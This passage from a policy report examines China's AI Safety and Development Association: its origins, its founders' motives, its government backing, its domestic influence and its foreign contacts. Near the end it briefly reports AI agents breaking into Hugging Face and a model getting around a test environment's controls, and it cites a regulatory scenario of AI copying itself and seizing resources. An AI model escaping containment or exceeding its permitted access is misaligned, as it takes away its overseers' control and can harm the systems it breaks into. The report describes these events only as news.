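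According to AI Frontiers, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with British and American ones in the risks studied and the methods used. His view carries some weight because Anthropic runs such evaluations on its own models. Elmgren, Singer and Guest considered the work a significant step forward but thought Chinese risk evaluation was still far less developed than American and British work. Both views can be right, because Chinese researchers can study the same dangers in similar ways and still have less experience and fewer people.

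The results need some caution because each model's colour depends on boundaries that the laboratory called "preliminary". All 18 models were also available by the time the evaluation ended on 10 July 2025, and testing such models differs from examining one before its public release. The five closed models may have refused tasks they could do, which a tester with special access would find. This matters less for the 13 open models, whose safeguards outsiders can try to remove. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, so a Chinese tester can learn a good deal without their help, but only after release, when the risk is harder to contain.

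The July 2025 finding that every model was green for cyber offence is also out of date, because it doesn't cover later systems. The Star reported that by May 2026 UK AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

Shanghai AI Lab continued this work in February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which made changes in five risk areas. The update added 17 harder scenarios to the lab's test of autonomous cyberattacks and introduced a method that repairs software flaws automatically by pitting attack against defence. It also tested whether combinations of safeguards could make models safer without weakening their core abilities. The update therefore moved from measuring risks towards reducing them, which is a large part of what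 a safety institute does.

Concordia AI has meanwhile taken its work on risk management to the Chinese developer Z.AI. In November 2026 the two published a risk management framework for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Neither organisation is a CnAISDA member, so technical safety work in China can evidently go ahead without the association.

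### Has CnAISDA gained any capacity of its own?

In October 2025, eight months after its launch, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. We found no later report that it had gained any of them. Its English website was still online on 1 April 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with extinction risks from AI, consulted the "About Us" page for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A small secretariat at Tsinghua could exist without public notice, but a testing team would be harder to overlook because it would need to show results.

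The association has begun to talk more about technical work. It organised a closed-door workshop on evaluation and standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "maturity model" for grading safety capabilities.

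Yao argued that open methods and reproducible evaluations build trust. Shanghai AI Lab's published report partly meets that standard, but CAICT's anonymous results do not. Agreeing on common publication rules would be a modest task for a network with no laboratory of its own, and it would give foreign researchers something they cannot get by writing to each member separately. The institute wrote that CnAISDA will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but it credited the work presented that evening to Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab and mentioned no joint test or shared results.

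## Why was it created, and are its founders sincere about AI risk?

CnAISDA's lack of staff and testing fits two accounts of its origin. In the first, the founders fear an AI catastrophe and used the foreign safety institutes as an argument for getting their own government to act, but they may have been unable to get the money or authority for a laboratory. In the second, Beijing wanted a way into international talks, and famous scientists made its new body credible. The government would then have had little reason to give that body a laboratory.

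The best guides to which account is right are what the founders said to Chinese audiences and what they said before China had anything to gain from a safety institute. Speeches at international forums help little, since a diplomat would say the same things.

### The founders' records

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped to build the association, and MIRI quotes three of them. The table draws on both.

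| | Record abroad | Record in China |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | One of the main conveners of IDAIS; co-author of a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks | Warned the World AI Conference in July 2024 that AI could eliminate humanity |
| Xue Lan | Signed two of the three IDAIS statements that had appeared by mid-2025; co-author of the *Science* article | Chaired the advisory body that wrote the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms for AI; led the drafting of a paper on AI safety as a global public good |
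| Zeng Yi | Signed the 2023 extinction statement and a call to pause large AI experiments; briefed the UN Security Council | Sits on a national committee for AI governance; directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Fu Ying | Heads a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security | Led the drafting of a set of AI principles in 2019 |

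In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a one-sentence call for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Of the four, Singer and colleagues name only Zeng as a signatory. In the *Science* article, Yao and Xue, writing with Yoshua Bengio and many others, warned of large-scale misuse and of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems.

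Zeng has the clearest record of concern about AI risk from before November 2023, when the first safety institutes opened. He signed the call for a pause that March and the extinction statement in May, and in July he told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. The extinction statement did not ask for a pause, so his support for it is harder to dismiss by arguing that a pause would mostly have held back American companies, which were well ahead at the time. He has also kept to the same view. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

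Xue's advisory body published its norms for Chinese researchers and companies two years before the Bletchley summit. They include a call to keep AI always under human control, but the wording is ambiguous. "Safe, reliable, and controllable" is the usual Chinese formula for AI, as Concordia AI notes. An official who used it might mean control by the state. The same doubt applies to Fu's 2019 principles, which say that AI should be safe and controllable. The IDAIS statements that Xue later signed are less ambiguous because they describe existential risks from rogue or maliciously used systems.

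Yao's warning in Shanghai is the hardest to explain as diplomacy. At the opening of the World AI Conference on 4 July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." This was stronger than an official would have needed just to make China look responsible. Most of the audience was also Chinese. According to AI Frontiers, the conference was almost exclusively a domestic event until 2025, although its full title in 2024 included a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance".

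Yao also has something to lose if the government restricts AI. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI, and the undergraduate programme named after him has supplied talent to several of China's leading AI start-ups. But Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter, so Yao can probably speak more freely than a junior researcher.

Fu's record fits either account. She spent her career in the foreign ministry and became one of the highest-ranking women in its history. She was CnAISDA's most prominent advocate in Paris, and AI Frontiers later called her its main public spokesperson, but the association's website did not mention her in June 2025. A former vice minister would be an obvious choice to lead a diplomatic exercise. She would be just as useful to scientists who needed someone to explain them to foreign governments and help Beijing understand those governments.

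Nobody can observe motives directly. Singer and colleagues write in their summary that the experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, but in their conclusion they call that concern "authentic" without hedging. For Yao and Zeng, the evidence of sincerity is about as good as public statements can provide. It is somewhat weaker for Xue and inconclusive for Fu.

### How the idea reached Paris

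Until mid-2024 there was no sign that China would found a safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference that June, where Chinese and Western experts discussed AI safety on a panel. Comments by Max Tegmark, who later spoke at the Paris launch, led several Chinese panellists to say they liked the idea of a Chinese institute.

A month later, the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, which gave the enthusiasts an official text to cite. The text was vague about which risks the system would cover. The plenum's decision grouped AI with pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, by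 calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large models controllable.

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* reports that pressure also came from abroad. Matt Sheehan, who has written on Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, published this guide after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. He says that China did not want to miss the International Network's first meeting, which the Biden administration was preparing for November 2024. International contacts in AI policy told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began to press the government to create one.

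Sheehan gives this account in a footnote and does not name the contacts, so outsiders cannot check it. If he is right, the body was created partly at the request of foreigners, some of whom now find its outward-looking character suspicious. Both motives also appear in his account, since the government did not want to be excluded and the experts saw this as an opportunity.

Several groups then tried to become China's safety institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent a national institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led the new Beijing institute. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. That is the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name, so the name was in use five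 months before Paris. The Beijing institute stayed outside the association, but Zeng appears among the association's leaders.

Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy also competed to control the new body, and that the government eventually chose an association of existing organisations. Singer and colleagues think the coalition let the government avoid choosing one organisation over the others. The compromise came too late for the meeting in San Francisco, and the founders launched their association in Paris three months later. Their decision to go ahead suggests that an invitation to the San Francisco meeting was not their only purpose, but Paris was also a good diplomatic occasion. France had invited Chinese leaders early, whereas they believed that Britain had invited them to Bletchley at the last minute.

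The competition suggests that status was another motive. The national counterpart to the British and American institutes can expect foreign visitors and better access to officials. Singer and colleagues expect most of CnAISDA's influence to come from the "political capital" that its members and experts gained from the launch. Scientists who are sincere about AI risk can also want status, since they need influence to change policy. That would explain why people who agreed about the danger still set up rival institutes.

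### Signs of a diplomatic purpose

One reason to see the association as a diplomatic project is that it mainly represents China abroad. This matters less if Sheehan's account is correct, because a body that its founders designed to meet a foreign condition for entry would naturally have a mostly international role. The choice of forum is also a little surprising for a purely diplomatic project, because Beijing usually prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, where it has many allies. Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA as a sign that Beijing was willing to talk elsewhere.

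The English-only website is better evidence that CnAISDA was thinking first of foreign readers, although the association has also addressed people in China. In July 2025 it hosted a plenary at the World AI Conference, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes as the conference's first on AI safety. There the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In AI Frontiers' view, many in the audience at the association's panels were hearing about subjects such as technical verification for the first time.

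The order of "safety" and "development" in the association's name deserves little weight, since Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance used both orders in its English report on the launch. China's 2023 rules on generative AI had called for equal emphasis on development and safety, so a Chinese body of this kind was likely to have both words in its name whatever its founders believed.

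Singer and colleagues think it possible that the government added CCID, an industrial think tank, to speak for industry. If so, the government wanted a counterweight to the safety advocates from the start. Wang (汪, 2025) reports in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, that CCID later helped to present a set of safety commitments for Chinese AI companies at the Shanghai session, together with CAICT, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. The new text added a section on preventing risks from frontier AI to an earlier set of commitments. This is slight evidence that CCID supports safety work rather than obstructing it, but companies had signed the commitments voluntarily, so an industry advocate had little reason to object.

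### From a claim of government support to confirmation

The diplomatic account holds only if the Chinese government backed the association. In February 2025 the evidence for this came almost entirely from the founders. DigiChina reports that the official list of side events at the Paris summit called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", but the organisers may well have supplied that description. According to Tsinghua CISS, Fu told her Paris audience that the network had government support. Chinese state media covered the launch widely, which they would hardly have done if the leadership disapproved, but no official had publicly endorsed it.

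By June, Singer and colleagues considered the founders' claim of government backing credible, but could not say which part of the government had provided it. They suggested the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body. Four months later, the same three authors reported in AI Frontiers that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the backing.

They did not name the official, but Huo Fupeng is a likely candidate. He directs the centre for innovation-driven development at the NDRC, the organisation the official came from. Wang reports that he spoke publicly at the association's session in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, between the two publications. Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor of Shanghai, also spoke. No source confirms that Huo was the official.

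Sheehan goes further, writing that "I and others were told" that the association is under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. This is hearsay, though Sheehan is well placed to hear it. He is also not fully independent of the Carnegie study, which thanks him for comments on a draft. It is now fairly certain that the government backs CnAISDA, but less certain that the NDRC directs it.

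The NDRC's involvement can support either account. It focuses mainly on economic growth and leads the national plan to spread AI through the economy. A government chiefly worried about loss of control might have chosen a regulator instead. But Sheehan also says that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership gave the NDRC the task of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. That would have made it a strong backer for safety advocates who wanted their concerns to reach the rest of the government.

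### Carnegie's answer: both

Singer and colleagues accept both accounts but apply them to different people. They believe the founders' concern is authentic, while the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They describe the association as a "passport" to important conversations about AI for the leadership, and as a platform that makes the experts' concern legitimate. They call these experts policy entrepreneurs because the experts promote an idea to a government they do not control.

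Both halves of this judgement can be true, since scientists and their government can want the same organisation for different reasons. But the half about the founders has better support, because they have left a public record over several years. For the government's motive, Singer and colleagues cite no document or named official, and elsewhere in the study they write more cautiously that the Party's support "may stem in large part" from its global ambitions. They may have heard more in their interviews, but what they published about the motive looks like an inference from two facts: the government gave the association a title but no budget or powers, and it has made growth its priority.

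That inference is reasonable, but CnAISDA may instead lack powers because the Chinese state prefers to handle AI risks through bodies that already have legal authority. Sheehan reports that the Cyberspace Administration, which used to concentrate on political content, has begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks and risks from AI agents as well. If such bodies handle AI risks within China, CnAISDA's weakness is only weak evidence of how worried the leadership is.

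The word "instrumental" may also draw too sharp a line between fearing AI and pretending to. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported in September that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology. A government with that view could sincerely support safety research and international talks without sharing Yao's fear that AI will eliminate humanity. It would also see no contradiction in promoting AI as fast as possible. Xi's language has moved closer to the scientists'. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". But he was speaking to an international audience, so this doesn't show which motive is stronger.

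Given Carnegie's distinction, Western researchers can learn from Yao what a leading Chinese scientist thinks about AI risk, and they can probably take him at his word. But they can't infer from his sincerity that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers.

### MIRI's "promising signal"

MIRI, by contrast, uses only the hopeful half. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists to show that they want to coordinate on AI. Both versions of the memo, published in April and July 2026, call CnAISDA China's own AI safety institute. They quote its website on the importance of AI governance to humanity's future and name Yao, Xue and Zeng as leaders who have spoken of the deadly potential of superhuman AI.

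MIRI's memo misdates the association's founding to June 2025 in both its April and July versions. The error probably comes from the Carnegie study, which was published in June 2025 and which MIRI cites for the leaders' names. As a result, the memo places Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" shortly after the founding, but he gave it about four months after. The error does not affect the argument, since Yao had been giving such warnings for at least a year.

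A more important problem is that MIRI took the leaders' names from Singer and colleagues but left out their opinion that the government mainly wants a global role and their finding that CnAISDA does not test frontier models. Someone who read only the memo could easily think CnAISDA was a Chinese equivalent of the British institute. The quotations are good evidence that influential Chinese scientists are worried, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state would agree to.

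### Has anyone called it a front?

We found no Western author who calls CnAISDA itself a front, a propaganda tool or a channel for acquiring technology. A fuller search might find one, especially among speeches and social media posts.

The closest source on this question is *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues on how Chinese AI models spread official narratives. It was published by the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. They argue that Chinese government bodies and companies present their idea of AI safety as matching international standards to encourage foreigners to adopt Chinese AI. Their section on this subject does not mention CnAISDA.

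Their best evidence comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the Cyberspace Administration published in 2025. It mentions "catastrophic risks" prominently without defining them. An accompanying expert opinion says the framework should win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand globally. The Chinese text also warns that illegal content from AI models could threaten "ideological security", a phrase the English version omits. Colville read the 2025 World AI Conference similarly in the newsletter *china chatbot 26*. He thought one of its main aims was to signal to foreigners, including about how Chinese and international attitudes to AI safety might align.

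The English and Chinese versions of CnAISDA's founding initiative both refer to catastrophic or existential risks, but they have one difference of the kind that Colville and colleagues describe. The English version opposes "the manipulation of public opinion" as well as disinformation, while the Chinese version mentions only making and spreading false information. The English phrase might have been awkward in Chinese, since the Party openly speaks of "guiding" public opinion. The difference might also be another case of loose translation.

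Colville and colleagues wrote the most sceptical Western text we found on Chinese safety diplomacy, but even they say it is "beyond question" that influential Chinese AI scientists take the risks of superintelligence seriously. They conclude that the government's own commitment appears limited, and support this by quoting Elmgren, Singer and Guest's judgement that frontier safety comes second to development and growth. Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who welcomed the association, made that judgement in their AI Frontiers article about CnAISDA.

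Colville and colleagues, however, give a reason to be wary of those authors. They argue that Western organisations concerned with superintelligence have looked for common ground with China and pushed political risks aside. They name the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Guest works and which published his 2024 study with Elmgren, as one of these organisations. People who hope for a Chinese partner may be too ready to see one. But Guest and Elmgren did consider political risks in their study, though they thought some cooperation was worthwhile. They advised against working with the Cyberspace Administration because of its role in censorship, and warned about tests for slander of the Party.

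Some facts could also support an accusation that CnAISDA is a channel for acquiring technology. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, so American organisations need a licence to export technology to it. The US government usually justifies such listings by citing links to a foreign military. CCID also has ties to the military industry. Singer and colleagues add that American policymakers fear that technical cooperation with China could improve capabilities with military uses. These are reasons to be careful about what to share with individual members. But showing that CnAISDA itself is a channel for acquiring technology would require at least one case in which it obtained something sensitive, and we found no report of one.

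## Has it changed AI safety policy or practice inside China?

Singer and colleagues judged CnAISDA mainly by its influence at home because Beijing gives up very little by having a body speak for China abroad. That role places no requirements on Chinese developers, whereas compulsory tests or limits on releases would slow some companies down. Domestic influence also mattered for a practical reason, since a dangerous failure could happen first in a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese leaders may worry more about models their own citizens use than about foreign ones restricted by the country's internet controls.

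In June 2025, a Carnegie paper proposed an early test, the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai the following month. The test was how seriously China's top leaders engaged with frontier safety there, and whether concrete commitments followed. This is easy to apply but measures the association's influence only roughly, because a premier may talk about safety for a foreign audience, and companies may sign a pledge because a ministry's think tank asked them to.

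### The Shanghai conference of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the conference on 26 July. According to Concordia AI, whose staff attended, he acknowledged that AI's risks had drawn widespread attention and argued that humans should always control AI. But he had said much the same at the 2024 conference, before the association existed. Concordia AI found little new on safety in the official summary of his speech, but noted that he discussed some of these topics in more depth in his full remarks, which the government did not publish.

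The news in his speech was a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, which would spread the benefits of AI and help poorer countries use it. In AI Frontiers, the Carnegie writers took this as a sign that China's international approach increasingly centred on spreading the technology.

The conference also produced a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Several were close to what CnAISDA's founders had asked for in Paris, such as shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept. The plan also covered emergency response and a global system for sharing information about threats. But the organisers issued it in the conference's name, not the central government's, and no ministry publicly took charge of carrying it out.

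CnAISDA's part of the event was a three-hour plenary on development and safety. Participants included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about loss of control, and two foreign Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. Concordia AI's account also identifies Huo Fupeng as the NDRC official who first publicly confirmed the government's backing.

This was the conference's first plenary on safety, so the association had given the subject more prominence. But the number of smaller forums on AI safety and governance barely rose, from 15 in 2024 to 16, by Concordia AI's count. Carnegie's test gave a weak result on top leaders' engagement, since Li's message had hardly changed in a year.

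### The company commitments

Most of the commitments companies made after CnAISDA's launch were ones they had already made. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed a set of safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with CAICT. They promised to fund safety teams, test their systems, protect data and infrastructure, and allow more outside oversight. They also promised to research frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and AI in robots.

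According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the companies that signed the commitments to report on their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share how they judge risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks as references. The commitments were voluntary, and a company that ignored the request faced no penalty under them.

The version released at CnAISDA's plenary in July kept five of the six commitments unchanged and added a seventh, to take part in international dialogue on safety. The commitment on frontier research became broader and vaguer. Companies now promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but the new version dropped the references to agents and robots and did not define frontier risks.

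It is unclear whether DeepSeek, by then the best-known Chinese developer, endorsed the new text. AI Frontiers reported that it was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. But Concordia AI reported that a new website from CAICT and the AIIA listed five companies joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Neither source explains the difference. DeepSeek may have declined to sign and the website may have carried over the old names, or DeepSeek may only have stayed away from the launch.

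The five new signatories were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which mostly sell phones, telecoms equipment or cybersecurity products. None is a leading developer of frontier models, so their signatures extended the commitments to more companies but added little where the risk of catastrophe is greatest.

It is hard to establish what the companies have done. The website summarised 43 common practices for meeting the commitments, but Concordia AI found the entries relatively generic, with little detail about any one company. An outsider could not learn from them how many people work on safety at Alibaba or which dangerous abilities Baidu tests for.

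CnAISDA mainly provided the occasion. The AIIA and CAICT launched the original commitments, CAICT collected the examples of good practice, and the two ran the website together. CAICT is a member of CnAISDA, so its work can loosely be counted as CnAISDA's. But CAICT had started this work without CnAISDA and could probably have continued it alone.

### The promises made in Seoul

Three Chinese companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries first made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These require a company to produce a safety framework with risk thresholds and to take protective action if a model reaches one. Singer and colleagues report that Zhipu signed in Seoul, and that 01.AI and MiniMax signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. The Chinese commitments are similar in some ways but put less emphasis on defining risk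 thresholds.

In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, while compliance elsewhere was patchy. The article gives no breakdown by company, and we could not verify the claim. It reflects worse on Zhipu, which had 17 months to comply, than on the other two, which had eight.

The claim may be out of date for Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Its risk management framework for open-weight models, written with Concordia AI, is the kind of document Zhipu promised in Seoul. Publishing a framework does not prove that Z.AI follows it when releasing a model. We could not establish whether 01.AI or MiniMax has published anything comparable.

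### The verdict of October 2025

Three months after the conference, the Carnegie authors wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA was "potentially a kernel of important things to come" but had so far taken little substantive action against risks of global scale. They judged that China put growth ahead of frontier safety in its diplomacy as well as its domestic policy. Within China, they were most encouraged by the model evaluations at Shanghai AI Lab, a CnAISDA member with its own staff and computers.

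They did not say outright whether China had passed the test they set in June. On the evidence they reported, it had passed only in part, because the companies had widened their promises slightly and the leadership had added little. Eight months is a short time in which to change a government's policy, though. They consider the best test to be whether the association can help China move from talking about frontier risks to acting on them.

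### Did it influence the leadership?

The most hopeful claim about CnAISDA's influence comes from Singer and colleagues, who wrote that a recent speech by Xi Jinping suggested the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership's thinking. They were apparently referring to his speech at an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. It was only the Politburo's second session on the subject. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

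They wrote "may" and offered no evidence of a meeting, memo or adviser connecting the association to the session. The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the association. At the Shanghai conference in July, Zheng warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. His fears are much like Andrew Yao's, but we do not know whether he raised them at the April session or whether anyone in the association had influenced him.

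The table separates the known links from the inferred ones.

| Date | Step | Who took it | Known link to CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, with a loss-of-control scenario | Bodies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration | None; five months before the launch |
| February 2025 | New national emergency plan that covers AI risks | Central government | None; two weeks after the launch |
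| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Party leadership | None; Singer and colleagues infer possible influence |
| July 2025 | Revised company commitments | CAICT and the AIIA | Launched at its plenary; CAICT is a member |
| September 2025 | Version 2.0 of the framework | Cyberspace Administration | None known |
| May 2026 | Guidelines for AI agents | Cyberspace Administration, NDRC and industry ministry | Indirect: the NDRC backs it, and two members work for the ministry |
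| July 2026 | Xi's speech on AI at WAIC | Xi Jinping | None known |

The dates weaken the case for giving CnAISDA much of the credit. The emergency plan replaced one from 2005, so officials had almost certainly drafted most of it before the association appeared in Paris. People around the Cyberspace Administration had also been thinking about loss of control before then. CNA reports that the regulator's 2024 framework did not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, the regulator added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on its website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

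The founders may still have influenced policy. Policy ideas often reach Chinese officials mainly through academics, and much of this advice never becomes public. Xue Lan was advising the government on AI long before 2025. Experts from member institutions may well have helped with version 2.0, but probably as individuals or for their own institutions. Outsiders cannot tell what difference the association made.

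The new language also went further than the rules. In September 2025, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines on how companies should respond to AI emergencies. They sort incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grade them at four levels, the most serious of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* connects the guidelines with Xi's call in April for emergency response, but notes that they mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't mention loss of control. A month later, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the article created no new duties for developers.

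### Loss of control reaches the top in 2026

Policy became more specific in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to CNA. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

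Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, which he had never done before. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, identified his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. At a Politburo session in January, he had used the term about future technologies in general. The official English summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), has only the milder wording that AI should be "always under human control". It also lists China's promises to other countries: 5,000 training places, centres for using AI and a weather-warning system. None concerned the safety of frontier models.

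The conference's chair urged countries in a statement to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The chair also backed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded in Shanghai the day before the conference. Beijing had turned the proposal for the organization into an intergovernmental body within a year, while CnAISDA still had no reported staff or budget.

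Arcesati doubted that Xi's words showed concern about AI systems with goals of their own. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control or cybersecurity, and an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech was about preserving human judgement and power more broadly. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real but modest shift. In her view, Chinese decision makers had treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while China's models lagged behind American ones. Now that China's models were close to the frontier, Beijing had to engage with such concerns if it wanted to lead internationally. Her explanation doesn't involve CnAISDA, and it fits the timing better than one that depends on the association.

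*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives differing views of how much practice has changed. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" still mostly meant security and control of information. He found that the leading developers treated safety as a legal obligation and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo, who attended many of the safety sessions, thought China's safety community had made a lot of progress in a year and should now be taken seriously. He called CnAISDA's launch an important milestone but gave most of his attention to Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing.

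Triolo and Graylin were partly describing different people, since safety researchers can make rapid progress while the companies that train the models carry on as before. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could demand a rival's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. Graylin's evidence therefore counts for more on the question of domestic influence, although it comes from conversations with people he does not name.

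CnAISDA was less visible at the 2026 conference than at the 2025 one, where it held a public plenary with a full recording and new company commitments. In 2026, the only event we found under its own name was a closed-door workshop on the evening of 18 July. More than 70 people came, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Yao spoke about misuse, loss of control over longer periods and "cognitive erosion", and Xue presented work on assessing national AI capability. The institute's report names no Chinese official among the speakers and mentions no new commitment. The workshop therefore gives outsiders no sign that CnAISDA's influence is growing, though a private meeting can be more useful than a public one.

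By September, Chinese officials were describing loss of control in concrete terms. CNA reported that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The warning followed two very similar incidents: in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and in August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British test environment. Those incidents are a more obvious cause of the new tone than anything CnAISDA is known to have done.

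Beijing has not slowed AI down in response. Since early 2026 it has pushed to bring the technology into every industry, and state media dismissed American calls for a slower pace as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing can hold products back, however, as it showed in 2023, when Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI. The safety assessments in those rules dealt mainly with politically sensitive content, and we found no case in which China has delayed a model because of a catastrophic risk.

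## What contact has it had with Western safety institutes?

The founders set up CnAISDA mainly to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes, so its foreign contacts are a fairer measure of it than its influence at home. By July 2026 it had brought foreign scientists and a few foreign officials to its events, but we found no record that it had met with the British or American institute or done any research or testing with either. Some of its members and leaders have had closer foreign contacts outside the association.

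### Contacts up to July 2026

| Date | Contact | Kind | Chinese side | Foreign side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Launch in Paris | Attendance at an event | CnAISDA | Think tanks, campaigners and an industry body; the organisers named no safety institute |
| By May 2025 | Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research | Joint research, but only an agenda | Xue Lan, as an individual expert | More than 100 experts from around the world |
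| 20 May 2025 | First UK–China dialogue on AI, in Beijing | Government dialogue | Five government bodies, without CnAISDA | British officials, including some from UK AISI's parent ministry |
| By June 2025 | Red-teaming: attacking AI models to find their flaws | Joint testing | BAAI, a member | Singapore |
| July 2025 | Plenary at WAIC in Shanghai | Attendance at an event | CnAISDA | Individual scientists, including Yoshua Bengio |
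| 18 July 2026 | Workshop on evaluation and standards in Shanghai | Private meeting | CnAISDA | Members of British, American, Dutch and other delegations, and embassy officials |

The table may be missing some contacts. We did not search for contacts with the EU AI Office or the French and Canadian institutes, or for later rounds of the UK–China dialogue. We also did not check who attended the 2026 AI summit in India, who took part in the International Network's joint tests, or what happened after July 2026. Private contact may also go unreported, since institutes have no duty to announce phone calls or visits.

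The July 2026 workshop is the closest CnAISDA is known to have come to meeting Western institutes in its own name. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reported that the guests included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science and technology officials from foreign embassies. It did not name the guests or their employers. A delegation to a trade conference can consist of business people and academics, so we can't tell whether anyone from UK AISI or CAISI attended.

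The guests discussed the role of safety institutions and the mutual recognition of standards. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results if the tests meet agreed requirements, so a developer would not have to repeat them. That would be real technical cooperation, but the institute reported only that the guests discussed it.

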